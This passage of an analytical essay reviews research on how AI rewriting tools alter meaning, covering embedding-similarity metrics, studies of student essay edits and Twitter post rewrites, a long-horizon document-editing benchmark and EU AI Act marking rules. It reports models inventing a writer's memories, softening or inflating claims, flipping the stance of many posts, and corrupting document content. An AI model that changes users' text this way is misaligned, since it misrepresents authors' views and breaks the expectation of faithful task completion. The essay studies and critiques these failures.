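JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words at the same rates and 1 if they share no words. For the bus-lane comment, the result is 0.05 for Rewrite A (the correction), 0.57 for Rewrite B (the formal version) and 0.02 for Rewrite C (the reversal). The reversal scores as closest to the source, as it does with BLEU.

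The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. With the general prompt, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48, and GPT-5-mini changed the essays the most, with many scoring above 0.7. With the "minimal" prompt, the averages were 0.57 for Claude Haiku, 0.58 for Gemini and 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Claude Haiku replaced more words with the "minimal" prompt than with the general one, which a prompt that said "rewrite" would explain better than one that asked for minimal edits.

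The types of words changed as well:

| Change from the first draft | Students' revisions | AI, general prompt | AI, "minimal" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | usually under 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | usually under 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |

The paper interprets the loss of pronouns as a move away from first-person argument. That is plausible, but the count also includes pronouns such as "it" and "they".

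The general revisions also contained 37% to 54% more words with positive associations and 24% to 38% more with negative ones. The students' revisions typically changed either amount by less than 5%. The models apparently made the essays both more impersonal and more emotive.

These are large differences from what the students did, and they are reasonable evidence that a loosely worded request leads to extensive rewriting. They don't show that models ignore a request for minimal edits, because nobody made that request.

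### What the expert's comments added

In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording.

Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the experiment without the comments, and the grammar edits became far smaller. With the comments, the chart of changes in word types needs a scale reaching down to −40%. Without them, about −10% is enough. The distance between the embeddings of draft and revision fell by about two-thirds, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini. (What such distances say about meaning is a separate question.)

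The comments had a different effect on broader requests. Without them, the "minimal" prompt changed vocabulary about as much, averaging 0.59 and 0.60 for two of the models, and increased emotional language even more. The comments may have given the models something specific to work on in open-ended revisions, but led them to change more than grammar when asked for a grammar correction.

One of the printed essays shows how this could happen. When revising, a student who supported self-driving cars added a passage about why some people oppose them. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit of the same draft also added a passage on objections, citing hacking, legal liability and lost jobs. The student and the model were probably responding to the same expert comment. A grammar edit shouldn't add a list of objections, but the expert may well have asked for it.

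The paper's claim that models distort meaning even when asked only to fix grammar therefore depends heavily on the runs with comments. The runs without comments are a better guide to what happens when someone pastes in a draft and asks for a grammar check.

### How often the conclusion changed

The paper says the models "frequently" changed the writer's conclusion, even in grammar and minimal edits. It supports this with examples, such as one in which Claude Haiku reversed the comparison between perks and cons, but gives no count.

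The appendix prints six of the student essays with 24 AI versions, none of which clearly switches sides. The biggest change is to an essay about self-driving cars that opens with a car crash. The student weighs the arguments, is "wary of the notion of automatic cars" and would not buy one. In three of GPT-5-mini's five versions, the writer still wouldn't buy one but supports developing or introducing the technology under regulation. The student's own revision became more opposed, adding a thesis that society should not popularise self-driving cars.

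The model's and the student's versions of the same draft ended up with different positions. A good editor might have asked the student to state a clearer position, but only the student could say what that position was.

The printed essays can't show how often such changes happen, because there are only six and the researchers chose them to represent different kinds of writing. If the models reversed one essay in ten, more than half of random samples of six essays would contain no reversals.

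Some versions also contained invented evidence. In describing the crash, the student says only that the road was windy and slippery, and later mentions tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers in general. GPT-5-mini's general revision attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment". Its expanded version adds "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", although the student was not in the car. Expanding an essay calls for new material, but a model should not make up the writer's memories to supply it. A check of only whether the essay supports or opposes self-driving cars would miss these changes.

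### Softer and firmer claims

A text can stay on the same side while becoming more or less certain. The printed essays contain several examples from GPT-5-mini:

| Student's draft | GPT-5-mini's version | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are "proving that the hassle creates more danger than the convenience is worth" | "early results suggest the convenience may not outweigh the risks" | "Minimal" |
| Self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" | In the near term, they are "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" | Grammar |
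| "traffic incidents could eventually cease" | Self-driving technology "could substantially reduce the number and severity of crashes" | Grammar |

The first two student sentences come from an essay against self-driving cars and the third from an essay in favour, so the model softened claims on both sides. The students kept all three original claims in their own revisions after reading the expert's comments. They were writing opinion pieces and evidently wanted to sound sure, though the softer versions are arguably more accurate, since a few tests are unlikely to prove that a technology isn't worth the trouble.

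Essays by light users of AI can also become less certain. In the money experiment, one light user wrote that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". The model suggested saying that true happiness "often stems from relationships and experiences". The final essay makes the weaker claim that money is "not strictly necessary".

Other rewrites made claims firmer. One student wrote that self-driving cars would eliminate many jobs, which became "catastrophic job losses across multiple industries" in Claude Haiku's expanded version. Another student complained that half of a police officer's time "is wasted" on traffic. Claude Haiku changed this to "approximately half their working hours", which makes a loose complaint sound like a statistic. In their own revision, the student changed it to "a major portion".

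Abdulhai and colleagues didn't count hedges across the 86 essays, so it is unclear whether AI editing more often softens or strengthens claims. The examples suggest that this depends on the request, and that requests to expand a text are more likely to produce exaggeration.

### Scoring the stance of a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured changes in stance on a much larger scale. They had nine models improve Twitter posts about six contested topics. Eight were open models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, and the ninth was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna. LinkedIn had a similar feature for improving posts, which it discontinued after more than two years.

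Each model had instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and to write two or three sentences. It then received a request to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model produced five rewrites for every combination of post and request. The request for a more engaging post may be a problem because it could reasonably invite stronger language.

The researchers used five embedding models to score the posts. For each topic, they calculated the average embedding of human-written posts labelled "in favor" and of those labelled "against". They then measured a new post's cosine similarity to the first average (f) and to the second (a), and converted these into a score:

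score = e^(f ÷ T) ÷ (e^(f ÷ T) + e^(a ÷ T))

A score near 1 means "in favour" and a score near 0 means "against". T controls how strongly the score reacts to small differences, and the researchers tuned it on a small set of labelled posts. For example, if f is 0.60, a is 0.55 and T is 0.05, the score is 0.73. The final score is an average over the five embedding models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

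If x is the score of the original post and y is the score of the rewrite, the bias is:

β = y − x

One feminist wrote sarcastically that wanting to make the world better for everyone "makes me ugly". A Llama model changed this to a declaration that standing up for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, an increase (β) of 0.261.

The rewrites of one post resemble each other, so they don't count as 15 independent pieces of evidence. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model for each combination of language model and topic:

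β = average bias + effect of original stance + effect of this post + effect of this request + remaining variation

The post and request terms account for effects specific to each one, so a strange post that always leads to large shifts has less influence on the average bias.

The sample for each topic contained equal numbers of posts for and against, so a model that made both sides sound equally firmer would have an average bias of zero. For example, a shift from 0.7 to 0.9 for supporters would cancel out a shift from 0.3 to 0.1 for opponents. An average above zero means that the model moved posts towards "in favour" overall.

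### The direction of the shifts

The paper's main example is Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its rewrites shifted the stance of texts towards "in favour" on abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. All six shifts were statistically significant. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic had no significant bias.

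The shifts weren't consistently left or right, since they favoured both Clinton and Trump. A general preference for positive language might explain part of the pattern, though Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test this. The results were similar in a second task, where the models turned one-sentence arguments into posts. For example, the models tended to favour gun control.

The researchers also tested whether models push posts towards their own stated opinions. They had five of the models complete a statement beginning "Regarding {topic}, I believe that" and scored the answers the same way. Across the 30 combinations of model and topic, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and its average bias was 0.41.

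A correlation of 0.41 means that stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. This may overstate the link, because the same classifiers scored both the opinions and the rewrites, so an error that favoured one side of a topic would raise both scores. The models also mostly agreed with each other, so the 30 combinations provide less evidence than 30 unrelated cases would. The models expressed positive opinions about atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it. Asking a model what it thinks about a topic is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit other people's posts.

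### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis includes only rewrites that stayed on the same side of 0.5 as the original post, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them. The average bias therefore measures changes in strength and leaves out reversals.

This probably makes the bias look smaller. Suppose a model moves a post with a score of 0.45 towards "in favour". The analysis includes the rewrite if the score rises by 0.04 but excludes it if the score rises by 0.40.

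The appendix reports how often the predicted stance switched. These are the percentages for the proprietary model and for Gemma 3 12B when improving posts:

| Topic | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5.6 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.9 | 0.6 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
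| Atheism | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 19.3 |
| Donald Trump | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Feminism | 18.8 | 0.9 | 60.8 | 0.4 |
| Hillary Clinton | 2.3 | 0.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

When Gemma improved posts against feminism, the classifiers judged that 61% of the results supported feminism. The main analysis excludes these reversals, so it leaves out most of Gemma's rewrites of anti-feminist posts. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers included them.

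GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the stance of far fewer posts, but nearly one in five of its rewrites of anti-feminist posts were feminist. It reversed few posts on atheism, mostly in the opposite direction to Gemma.

Some of the reversals would be hard for an author to miss, which supports the researchers' reason for excluding reversals. A Llama model rewrote a post that ended with "#AbortionIsMurder" so that it ended with "#ProChoice". A Mistral model removed the sarcasm from a post mocking concern about melting ice and changed its hashtag from "#climatechangehoax" to "#ClimateAction". An author who posted either rewrite without reading it would still publish the opposite of what they meant.

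These figures are the closest thing in either study to a count of reversed conclusions. They come from short, often hostile or sarcastic posts, and mostly from small models, so they are a poor guide to how often a leading model would reverse the conclusion of a carefully considered essay.

### Polished wording and firmer opinion

The 0-to-1 score measures how clearly a text resembles one side's posts, not how strongly its author holds the opinion. A blunt five-word post can express total conviction and still get a middling score because it gives the classifiers little text to analyze.

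One of the published examples seems to show this problem. The original post, on the topic of atheism, reads "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" and scores 0.165. Gemma 3 27B's longer version adds thanks for "the ultimate gift of freedom" and scores 0.052, which is more strongly against atheism by the paper's measure. But the writer was plainly a devout Christian already, and the rewrite mainly adds religious vocabulary.

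Other examples show real changes. Someone wrote that people kept asking whether they were going to be a vicar, and that they were "scared it might actually happen". The rewrite changed the writer's attitude, making them "half-convinced it's my destiny" and having them ask for prayers. The score fell from 0.231 to 0.061.

Polishing could skew the scores if polished prose looked more like one side's posts, whereas an effect that made every post easier to classify would largely cancel out between the two sides. Suppose the human-written posts against feminism were mostly insults and those in favour were mostly earnest. Replacing an insult with a polite objection could then raise the score even if the writer still objected. The classifiers were also least accurate on feminism, at 82%, compared with 92% on climate change.

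The scale has no clear place for a balanced text either, because the classifiers learned only from posts that took a side. In another part of the study, Tsirtsis and colleagues found the same classifiers inadequate for texts with many neutral claims and used an LLM judge instead. A rewrite that became more neutral, as heavy users' essays did in the money experiment, might therefore get a misleading score.

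The researchers tested their method by adding one of six political statements to Gemma 3 12B's instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and comparing the results with those from the original instructions. As the statements became more liberal, the bias towards Clinton rose and the bias towards Trump fell. The bias in favour of abortion weakened as the statements became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

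This shows that the score responds to real differences in viewpoint. It doesn't show that the score would be zero for an editor who improved the prose and left the opinion alone, because a score that was always too high would still rise as viewpoints moved further apart. The researchers also found that classifiers trained on one type of text about abortion worked nearly as well on another, but people had written both types, so this doesn't rule out a problem with AI-polished prose either.

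Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving human participants in future work. People could read each original post and its rewrite, without knowing which is which, and say which sounds more favourable to the topic. It would also help to have careful human editors polish the same posts while keeping the opinion fixed. If the classifiers gave those versions an average bias of 0.05 on feminism, the same bias from an AI model would be no reason for concern.

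## How much change alters the meaning

Researchers often use embeddings to check whether AI rewrites keep the meaning of their sources, but they disagree about what the scores show.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three models polish or rephrase more than 10,000 texts, including stories, essays and political speeches. The cosine similarity between source and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases, and they concluded that the models had kept the core meaning. Van Nuenen concluded the same about personal stories, for which the three models' average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model as van Nuenen, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM), but took the shifts they found in student essays as evidence that AI editing changes the meaning.

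The three studies used different texts and prompts, so each could be right about its own rewrites. But we can't tell from the scores alone, because a similarity of 0.95 or 0.84 means little until we know how the same embedding model scores pairs of texts whose relationship is already clear.

### Every embedding model has its own scale

Sourati and colleagues used text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that gives almost any pair of texts a high similarity score. In a forum post titled *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user compared "Recession is happening in the economy" with a botanical description of tulips and got a score of 0.70. In another thread, *Embedding Results Scale Seems Off*, a developer reported that all ada-002 scores lie between 0.7 and 1, and advised treating texts as close only if they are within 0.01 or even 0.001 of each other, not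 0.1.

These tests are informal, but the problem is well known. Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces*, explains that scores from such models fall within a narrow, high range regardless of how closely the texts are related, although the models rank pairs of texts much as people do.

MiniLM's similarity scores span far more of the range. In van Nuenen's data, random pairs of texts averaged 0.22, and pairs from the same source, such as two Reddit posts, averaged 0.28.

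One rough way to compare the two models is to measure how far each score lies between unrelated texts and an exact copy:

rescaled score = (score − score for unrelated texts) ÷ (1 − score for unrelated texts)

| | Score | Unrelated texts | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues (87% of rewrites were above this) | 0.95 | about 0.70 | 0.83 |
| van Nuenen, GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
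| van Nuenen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| van Nuenen, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

After rescaling, the two studies' results look much the same, and the apparent gap between 0.95 and 0.84 comes mostly from the choice of embedding model.

The 0.70 is an unreliable reference point because it comes from short sentences about very different subjects. Two Reddit stories or two political speeches have more in common, so they probably score higher. If the reference point were 0.80, the rescaled value for a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.75. Sourati and colleagues could have measured this by scoring random pairs of their own texts, but they considered a control group unnecessary because each source is the baseline for its own rewrites. That reasoning works for comparing styles, but interpreting a similarity score also requires knowing how unrelated texts of the same kind score.

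Tacheny proposes a better correction, isotonic regression, which uses human similarity judgments to fit a curve that never slopes downwards. This can turn a misleading score of 0.95 into one closer to what people would give. But because the curve never slopes downwards, a reversed claim that scores higher than a faithful paraphrase, as in many of Frias's tests, still won't score lower after the correction.

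Even a perfectly calibrated embedding score might not measure whether a rewrite preserves meaning. OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page describes embeddings as measuring the "relatedness" of two texts, and a claim and its denial are closely related.

### Comparing AI edits with human revisions

Abdulhai and colleagues compared how far each essay's embedding moved when a model revised it with how far it moved when the student did, which is a more informative baseline than unrelated texts. The models' revisions moved the embeddings further and mostly in the same direction, while the students' revisions moved them a little in many directions.

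This is good evidence that models revise differently from students, but it doesn't show how far an essay can move before its meaning changes. The students kept most of their wording, so their revisions would have stayed close to the first drafts whether or not the argument had changed. They were also free to change their arguments, and at least one became more firmly opposed to self-driving cars. A short distance between drafts therefore doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same.

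The shared direction also has more than one possible explanation. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the essays were moving towards support for self-driving cars. But van Nuenen found that three models shifted all 13 markers of style in the same direction, so the essays could instead have been moving towards a common style. MiniLM may well react to style. In van Nuenen's study, rewrites that changed the style more tended to have slightly lower similarity scores (a correlation of −0.26). Van Nuenen took this to mean that heavier rewriting loses a little meaning, but it could equally mean that the score falls when only the style changes.

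The charts in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper may emphasise changes in style. The researchers plotted the essays' embeddings using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of texts varies most. If every AI revision is more formal than every draft, formality could easily become one of the main directions. The AI revisions would then sit in a region that no student essay occupied, as they do in the charts, even if every argument had survived. Human editors could test this by making the same essays formal while keeping every claim. If their versions moved in the same direction as the AI revisions, the shift would be mainly stylistic.

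For grammar edits at least, the shifts are also less alarming than they look in the charts. The average distances mentioned earlier for Gemini and GPT-5-mini are between 0.012 and 0.042. If these are cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity), the similarities are between 0.958 and 0.988, all higher than the averages that van Nuenen accepted as evidence of preserved meaning. So for these edits, the scores don't conflict, but the researchers interpret them differently.

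The printed examples are better evidence of changed meaning than any of the distances. One student's opening paragraph lists four objections to self-driving cars: they don't eliminate accidents, people would have to learn to use them, other industries would lose money, and the technology couldn't handle some situations. It then concludes in favour of the cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision reaches the same conclusion, but it reduces the four objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. It also adds the claim that continued investment is "the responsible course".

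Whether this changes the meaning depends on what we count as meaning. The rewrite keeps the student's position but drops the other side's view. A list of the claims that the model kept, dropped and added shows both facts separately, which a single distance can't do.

### How one reversed claim disappears in a long text

As another reference point, a researcher could take a rewrite that careful readers accept as faithful, reverse one claim in it, and score both versions against the source. If the reversed versions often score as high as the faithful ones, no cut-off will separate them. Frias found this kind of overlap for short instructions, and the problem is likely to be worse in essays and stories.

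A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program embeds a document by averaging the embeddings of its n sentences, each of length 1, and any two different sentences in the document have a similarity of 0.3. A rewrite copies everything except one sentence, which it reverses. Let s be the similarity between that sentence and its reversal, and suppose the reversal is as similar to the other sentences as the original was. The similarity between the two documents is then:

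1 − (1 − s) ÷ (n + 0.3 × n × (n − 1))

For s, we can use Truong and colleagues' scores for the "real" and "hoax" sentences about global warming. An ordinary embedding model gave 0.81, and the same model gave 0.39 after they trained it to detect negation.

| Sentences in the document | Ordinary model (s = 0.81) | Trained to notice negation (s = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
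| 20 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

The training greatly changes the score for a single sentence but barely changes the score for a page of text. Even with the better model, a copy of a 20-sentence story with one claim reversed would score 0.995. Van Nuenen's rewrites averaged 0.90 at best, so a faithful but thorough rewrite would normally score much lower than a copy with a serious error.

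Real embedding models usually process a passage as a whole instead of averaging its sentences, so their exact scores would differ. But they still compress the passage into one list of numbers, and one sentence is a small part of the passage.

By default, MiniLM also reads only the first 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and ignores the rest. The stories in van Nuenen's study average 244 words, so unless the researcher changed the setting or split up the texts, the scores for many stories leave out the ending. The same applies to the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' study. The opening paragraph with the four objections is already about 140 words long. If a rewrite reversed an essay's conclusion, which is the change that would worry most writers, the score might not change at all.

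Comparing texts passage by passage and reporting the lowest score would avoid both problems. It takes more work because models merge and split sentences, so a program first has to match the passages. It also doesn't make an embedding model better at detecting a missing "not". A two-way entailment check on each passage would be more promising for that, although these checks make mistakes too.

### What else the rewriting study measured

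Sourati and colleagues treated meaning as a secondary question and mainly studied whether AI makes people's writing more alike. They measured this with a score for writing complexity that combines vocabulary and sentence structure.

Researchers looked at about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variation in complexity trended downward in all three collections. That fits the idea that AI is making writing more uniform, but other things also changed over those years, and variation among the abstracts had already been falling.

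In a more direct test, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all now outdated, rewrote texts with prompts ranging from "Rephrase the following text" to requests for plain language or an academic style. For most combinations of model, prompt and text type, the rewrites varied less in complexity than the originals, typically by a fifth to a half. In one combination, Llama 3's grammar edits of abstracts, the rewrites varied more than the originals, but not significantly.

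Four of the researchers also checked the meaning by hand. They compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites and gave an average rating of 2.97 out of 3, so almost all 80 ratings were 3s. This is more convincing than the similarity scores, but the check was lenient, since a 3 allowed for "minor differences" in the information. It was also small. Even if one rewrite in ten had a serious error, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time.

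The stories were also fiction, where small changes of fact often do little harm. In one example, someone strapped to a chair can still twist from side to side, which becomes "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" in the academic-style rewrite. The event is the same, but nobody struggling in a chair would describe it that way. In an opinion piece or medical instructions, a much less noticeable change could matter more.

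The study also gives a reason to doubt that only the style changed. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political party from people's writing, then applied them to the rewrites. The classifiers' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06. The errors were also systematic. For speeches in the US Congress, the classifiers labelled speakers as Democrats more often after AI rewriting, even when the speakers were Republicans, a large effect (d = 1.35).

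The researchers treat this as a loss of stylistic clues. That may be right, but the classifiers worked from word frequencies or embeddings, which reflect what a speech is about as well as how it sounds. If the model softened a political claim, the speaker's party could become harder to recognise. Or, because the classifiers learned only from unedited speeches, they may associate polished prose with one party. Reading a sample of the speeches that changed label would help to settle which explanation is right. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, presents the 87% figure as a sign that the models largely kept the meaning, but doesn't mention that ada-002 usually gives high scores.

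### When small changes add up

People often ask for several rewrites of the same text, like the students who sent ChatGPT one prompt after another about a single passage. Each rewrite may seem harmless when compared only with the previous version, even as the text moves further from the source.

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who measured how models shift the stance of social media posts, provide a formula that can illustrate this. If x is the opinion in the original text, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), the opinion in the rewrite is:

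f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the model's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance from v that remains after a rewrite. If m is 0.9, each rewrite removes a tenth of that distance.

Suppose v is 0.7 and a writer starts with an opinion of 0.2, which is fairly firmly against. The first rewrite gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. If the same thing happens every time, the opinion after n rewrites is v + mⁿ(x − v):

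| Rewrites | Opinion in the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.64 |

No single rewrite moves the text by more than 0.05, but the text crosses the midpoint on the ninth rewrite. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one would probably approve them all. Comparing each version with the source would reveal the accumulated change much sooner.

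The repeated rewrites are only an illustration. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't feed posts back to a model repeatedly, and the values of m and v are invented. A real model might change a text a lot the first time and then leave its own prose mostly alone. It might also move the text in a new direction when the instruction changes. The formula also weakens strong support. With the same values, an opinion of 0.9 becomes 0.88.

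Tsirtsis and colleagues apply the formula to a different kind of repetition, in which an AI edits the posts that people on a social network read. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion by combining their starting opinion with the edited opinions of the people they follow. The weight on the starting opinion is the person's stubbornness, λ. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who keeps pressing the same opinion, v, on everyone.

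If all users are equally stubborn, influence is evenly balanced and the AI edits every post, the change in the average opinion in the long run is:

long-run shift = (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from a single edit

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9. If the average opinion starts at 0.2 and v is 0.7, a single edit moves it by 0.05, and the network eventually moves it by about 0.095, to just under 0.3. Repeatedly rewriting one text would bring its opinion ever closer to 0.7. The network stops much earlier because people keep returning to the opinion they started with. If they were more stubborn, with λ above about 0.47, the long-run shift would be smaller than the shift from a single edit.

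The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They estimated the effect of editing from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites and assumed that 60% of users always had the model edit their posts. For posts about abortion, the shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the smaller side.

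The ratio of 8.9 is the highest across the settings tested, and a ratio can be large because the single-edit shift is small. The study simulated opinions on a real network. Its result shows that a small bias could have a much larger effect if people influence each other roughly as the model assumes.

### Documents that models edit and restore

The benchmark DELEGATE-52 (2026) tests whether errors accumulate when a model makes a long series of edits to a document. It covers 52 professional domains, including coding, crystallography and music notation.

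Its method avoids scoring the edited document directly, which is hard because an edited document has no single correct version. The model first makes a substantial edit and is then told to undo it. For example, it might split a list of payments into one file per supplier and then merge the files back into the original list. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference in content is an error. Software written for each domain reads the document's content, so a change of formatting doesn't count as damage.

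The researchers tested 19 models. By the end of long workflows, the three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of document content. Letting models use tools didn't improve the results. Larger documents, longer series of edits and irrelevant files made the results worse.

The findings attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It puts strong models' losses at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, but less than 1% on average for Python code. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of a model's overall ability. They add that their experiment's simple tools don't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised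 tools.

A loss of 19% to 34% over 20 edits averages about 1% to 2% of the remaining content per edit. This average is a little misleading because the errors were sparse but severe. Several edits in a row could go well before one deleted or altered something important, so someone who checked only the first few might miss the damage.

The method has a weakness similar to the do-nothing problem, because a model that ignored both instructions would return the document intact and appear to have made no errors. The Microsoft researchers say their measure of corruption did not include whether the model completed the task, so a high fidelity score alone doesn't show that a model is a good editor.

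It is unclear how much of this applies to prose. The difference between Python and the other domains shows that the rate of damage depends heavily on the type of document, so neither 25% nor 1% is a safe estimate for an essay. Errors are also harder to define in prose than in an exact notation, since a changed adjective in a letter may or may not be an error, while a wrong digit in a crystal structure clearly is.

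A change of style often can't be undone. Suppose a model turns the bus-lane comment into Rewrite B and is then told to make it informal again. The model can't tell from "my mother reaches work more quickly" whether the writer originally put "mum", "mom" or "mother". If it guessed wrong, the voice would have changed, but every claim could still be correct. A round trip like this could therefore be a good way to measure how much of a voice one formal rewrite destroys.

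The test's results apply better to details in prose that are clearly right or wrong, such as names, dates, quantities and whether a sentence contains "not". A report that goes through 20 rounds of restructuring could lose these much as a data file does. People who polish a short draft once or twice face a smaller risk, and they usually read the result. The three strongest models all have successors, which may make fewer errors, so the 25% is best read as a result for the leading models of early 2026.

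### Where EU law draws the line

In the European Union, a company may have to mark edited text as AI output if the edit changes the meaning. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect. The duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not "substantially alter" the user's input or its semantics.

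This part of the law has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems on the EU market before that date four more months to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That period ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and companies that don't comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

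The law sets no numerical limit. Companies can use the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) to interpret the law. The Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for instance through small improvements to grammar and readability. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial must be assessed case by case.

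The examples show that the need for a mark doesn't depend on how many words change. AI translations need no mark, although they replace every word. Grammar corrections also need none, and neither does light polishing that leaves the substance, meaning, style and message unchanged. Summaries need a mark even if they add nothing.

Rewrite A of the bus-lane comment only corrects the grammar, so it is clearly exempt. Rewrite C deletes a single word, but this reverses a claim, so it goes beyond standard editing under the European Commission's definition. Rewrite B is harder to classify because it keeps the claims but changes the style completely. Under the definition, a material change that affects style is enough to go beyond standard editing. But the Commission also lists rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" as an example that needs a mark. Read strictly, that phrase requires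 all three to change, so Rewrite B would not fit the example.

If a change of style is enough to require a mark, the disagreement between the three embedding studies hardly matters for this rule. Van Nuenen's rewrites changed the style so much that they would probably need to be marked even if they had kept every claim.

A chatbot may correct one user's spelling and rewrite another user's whole letter, and the Commission says the duty doesn't apply to minor corrections. To use this exemption, the provider's software would have to identify minor edits automatically. A program that counted changed words would wrongly exempt Rewrite C, and so would many embedding checks. Marking everything would be simpler and would avoid those mistakes, but a text with one corrected comma would get the same mark as a text with an invented paragraph.

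The mark records that AI altered the text but not which claims changed, so it does little to help an author check whether a rewrite still represents their views. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also examined EU law, conclude that the shifts in opinion they measured are a problem but legal.

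## Scoring improvement and preservation together

A metric that measures only preservation gives its best score to an unchanged copy of the source, which is the do-nothing problem described earlier. The score a metric gives such a copy is its copy baseline.

A metric that measures only quality has the opposite fault, because it can't distinguish an improved text from a different one. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) compared four systems that correct learners' English in *JFLEG*. Two of the researchers ranked the results, and a neural system called CAMB16 came first. But when they looked closely at 100 sentences, they found that it had changed the meaning of 15. One learner had written, "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." CAMB16 turned this into "First, please let me buy something bad." The new sentence has no grammatical errors, so a program that checked only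 grammar would score it highly.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose four systems rewrite the same drafts, and we have reliable scores from 0 to 1 for preservation and for improvement over the source. The numbers here are invented.

| System | Preservation | Improvement | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Light editor | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
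| Polisher | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Replacer | 0.54 | 1.00 | **0.77** | 0.54 |

Averaging the scores ranks the replacer first, because its perfect prose makes up for losing nearly half the content. Asano, Mizumoto and Inui (2017) similarly scored grammar correction with a weighted sum of grammaticality, fluency and meaning preservation.

Multiplying the improvement and preservation scores favors a system that polishes the text over one that does well on only one measure. A system that scores 0 on either measure gets 0 overall, so copying the text unchanged scores 0, and a high score on one measure can't easily make up for a very low score on the other.

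A third rule sets a minimum for each score. If a system needs at least 0.9 for preservation and 0.3 for improvement, only the light editor qualifies. If we lower the preservation minimum to 0.7, the polisher also qualifies, and it has the higher improvement score. This rule suits faults that improvements elsewhere can't make up for, such as a reversed claim, but the choice of minimums largely determines which system wins.

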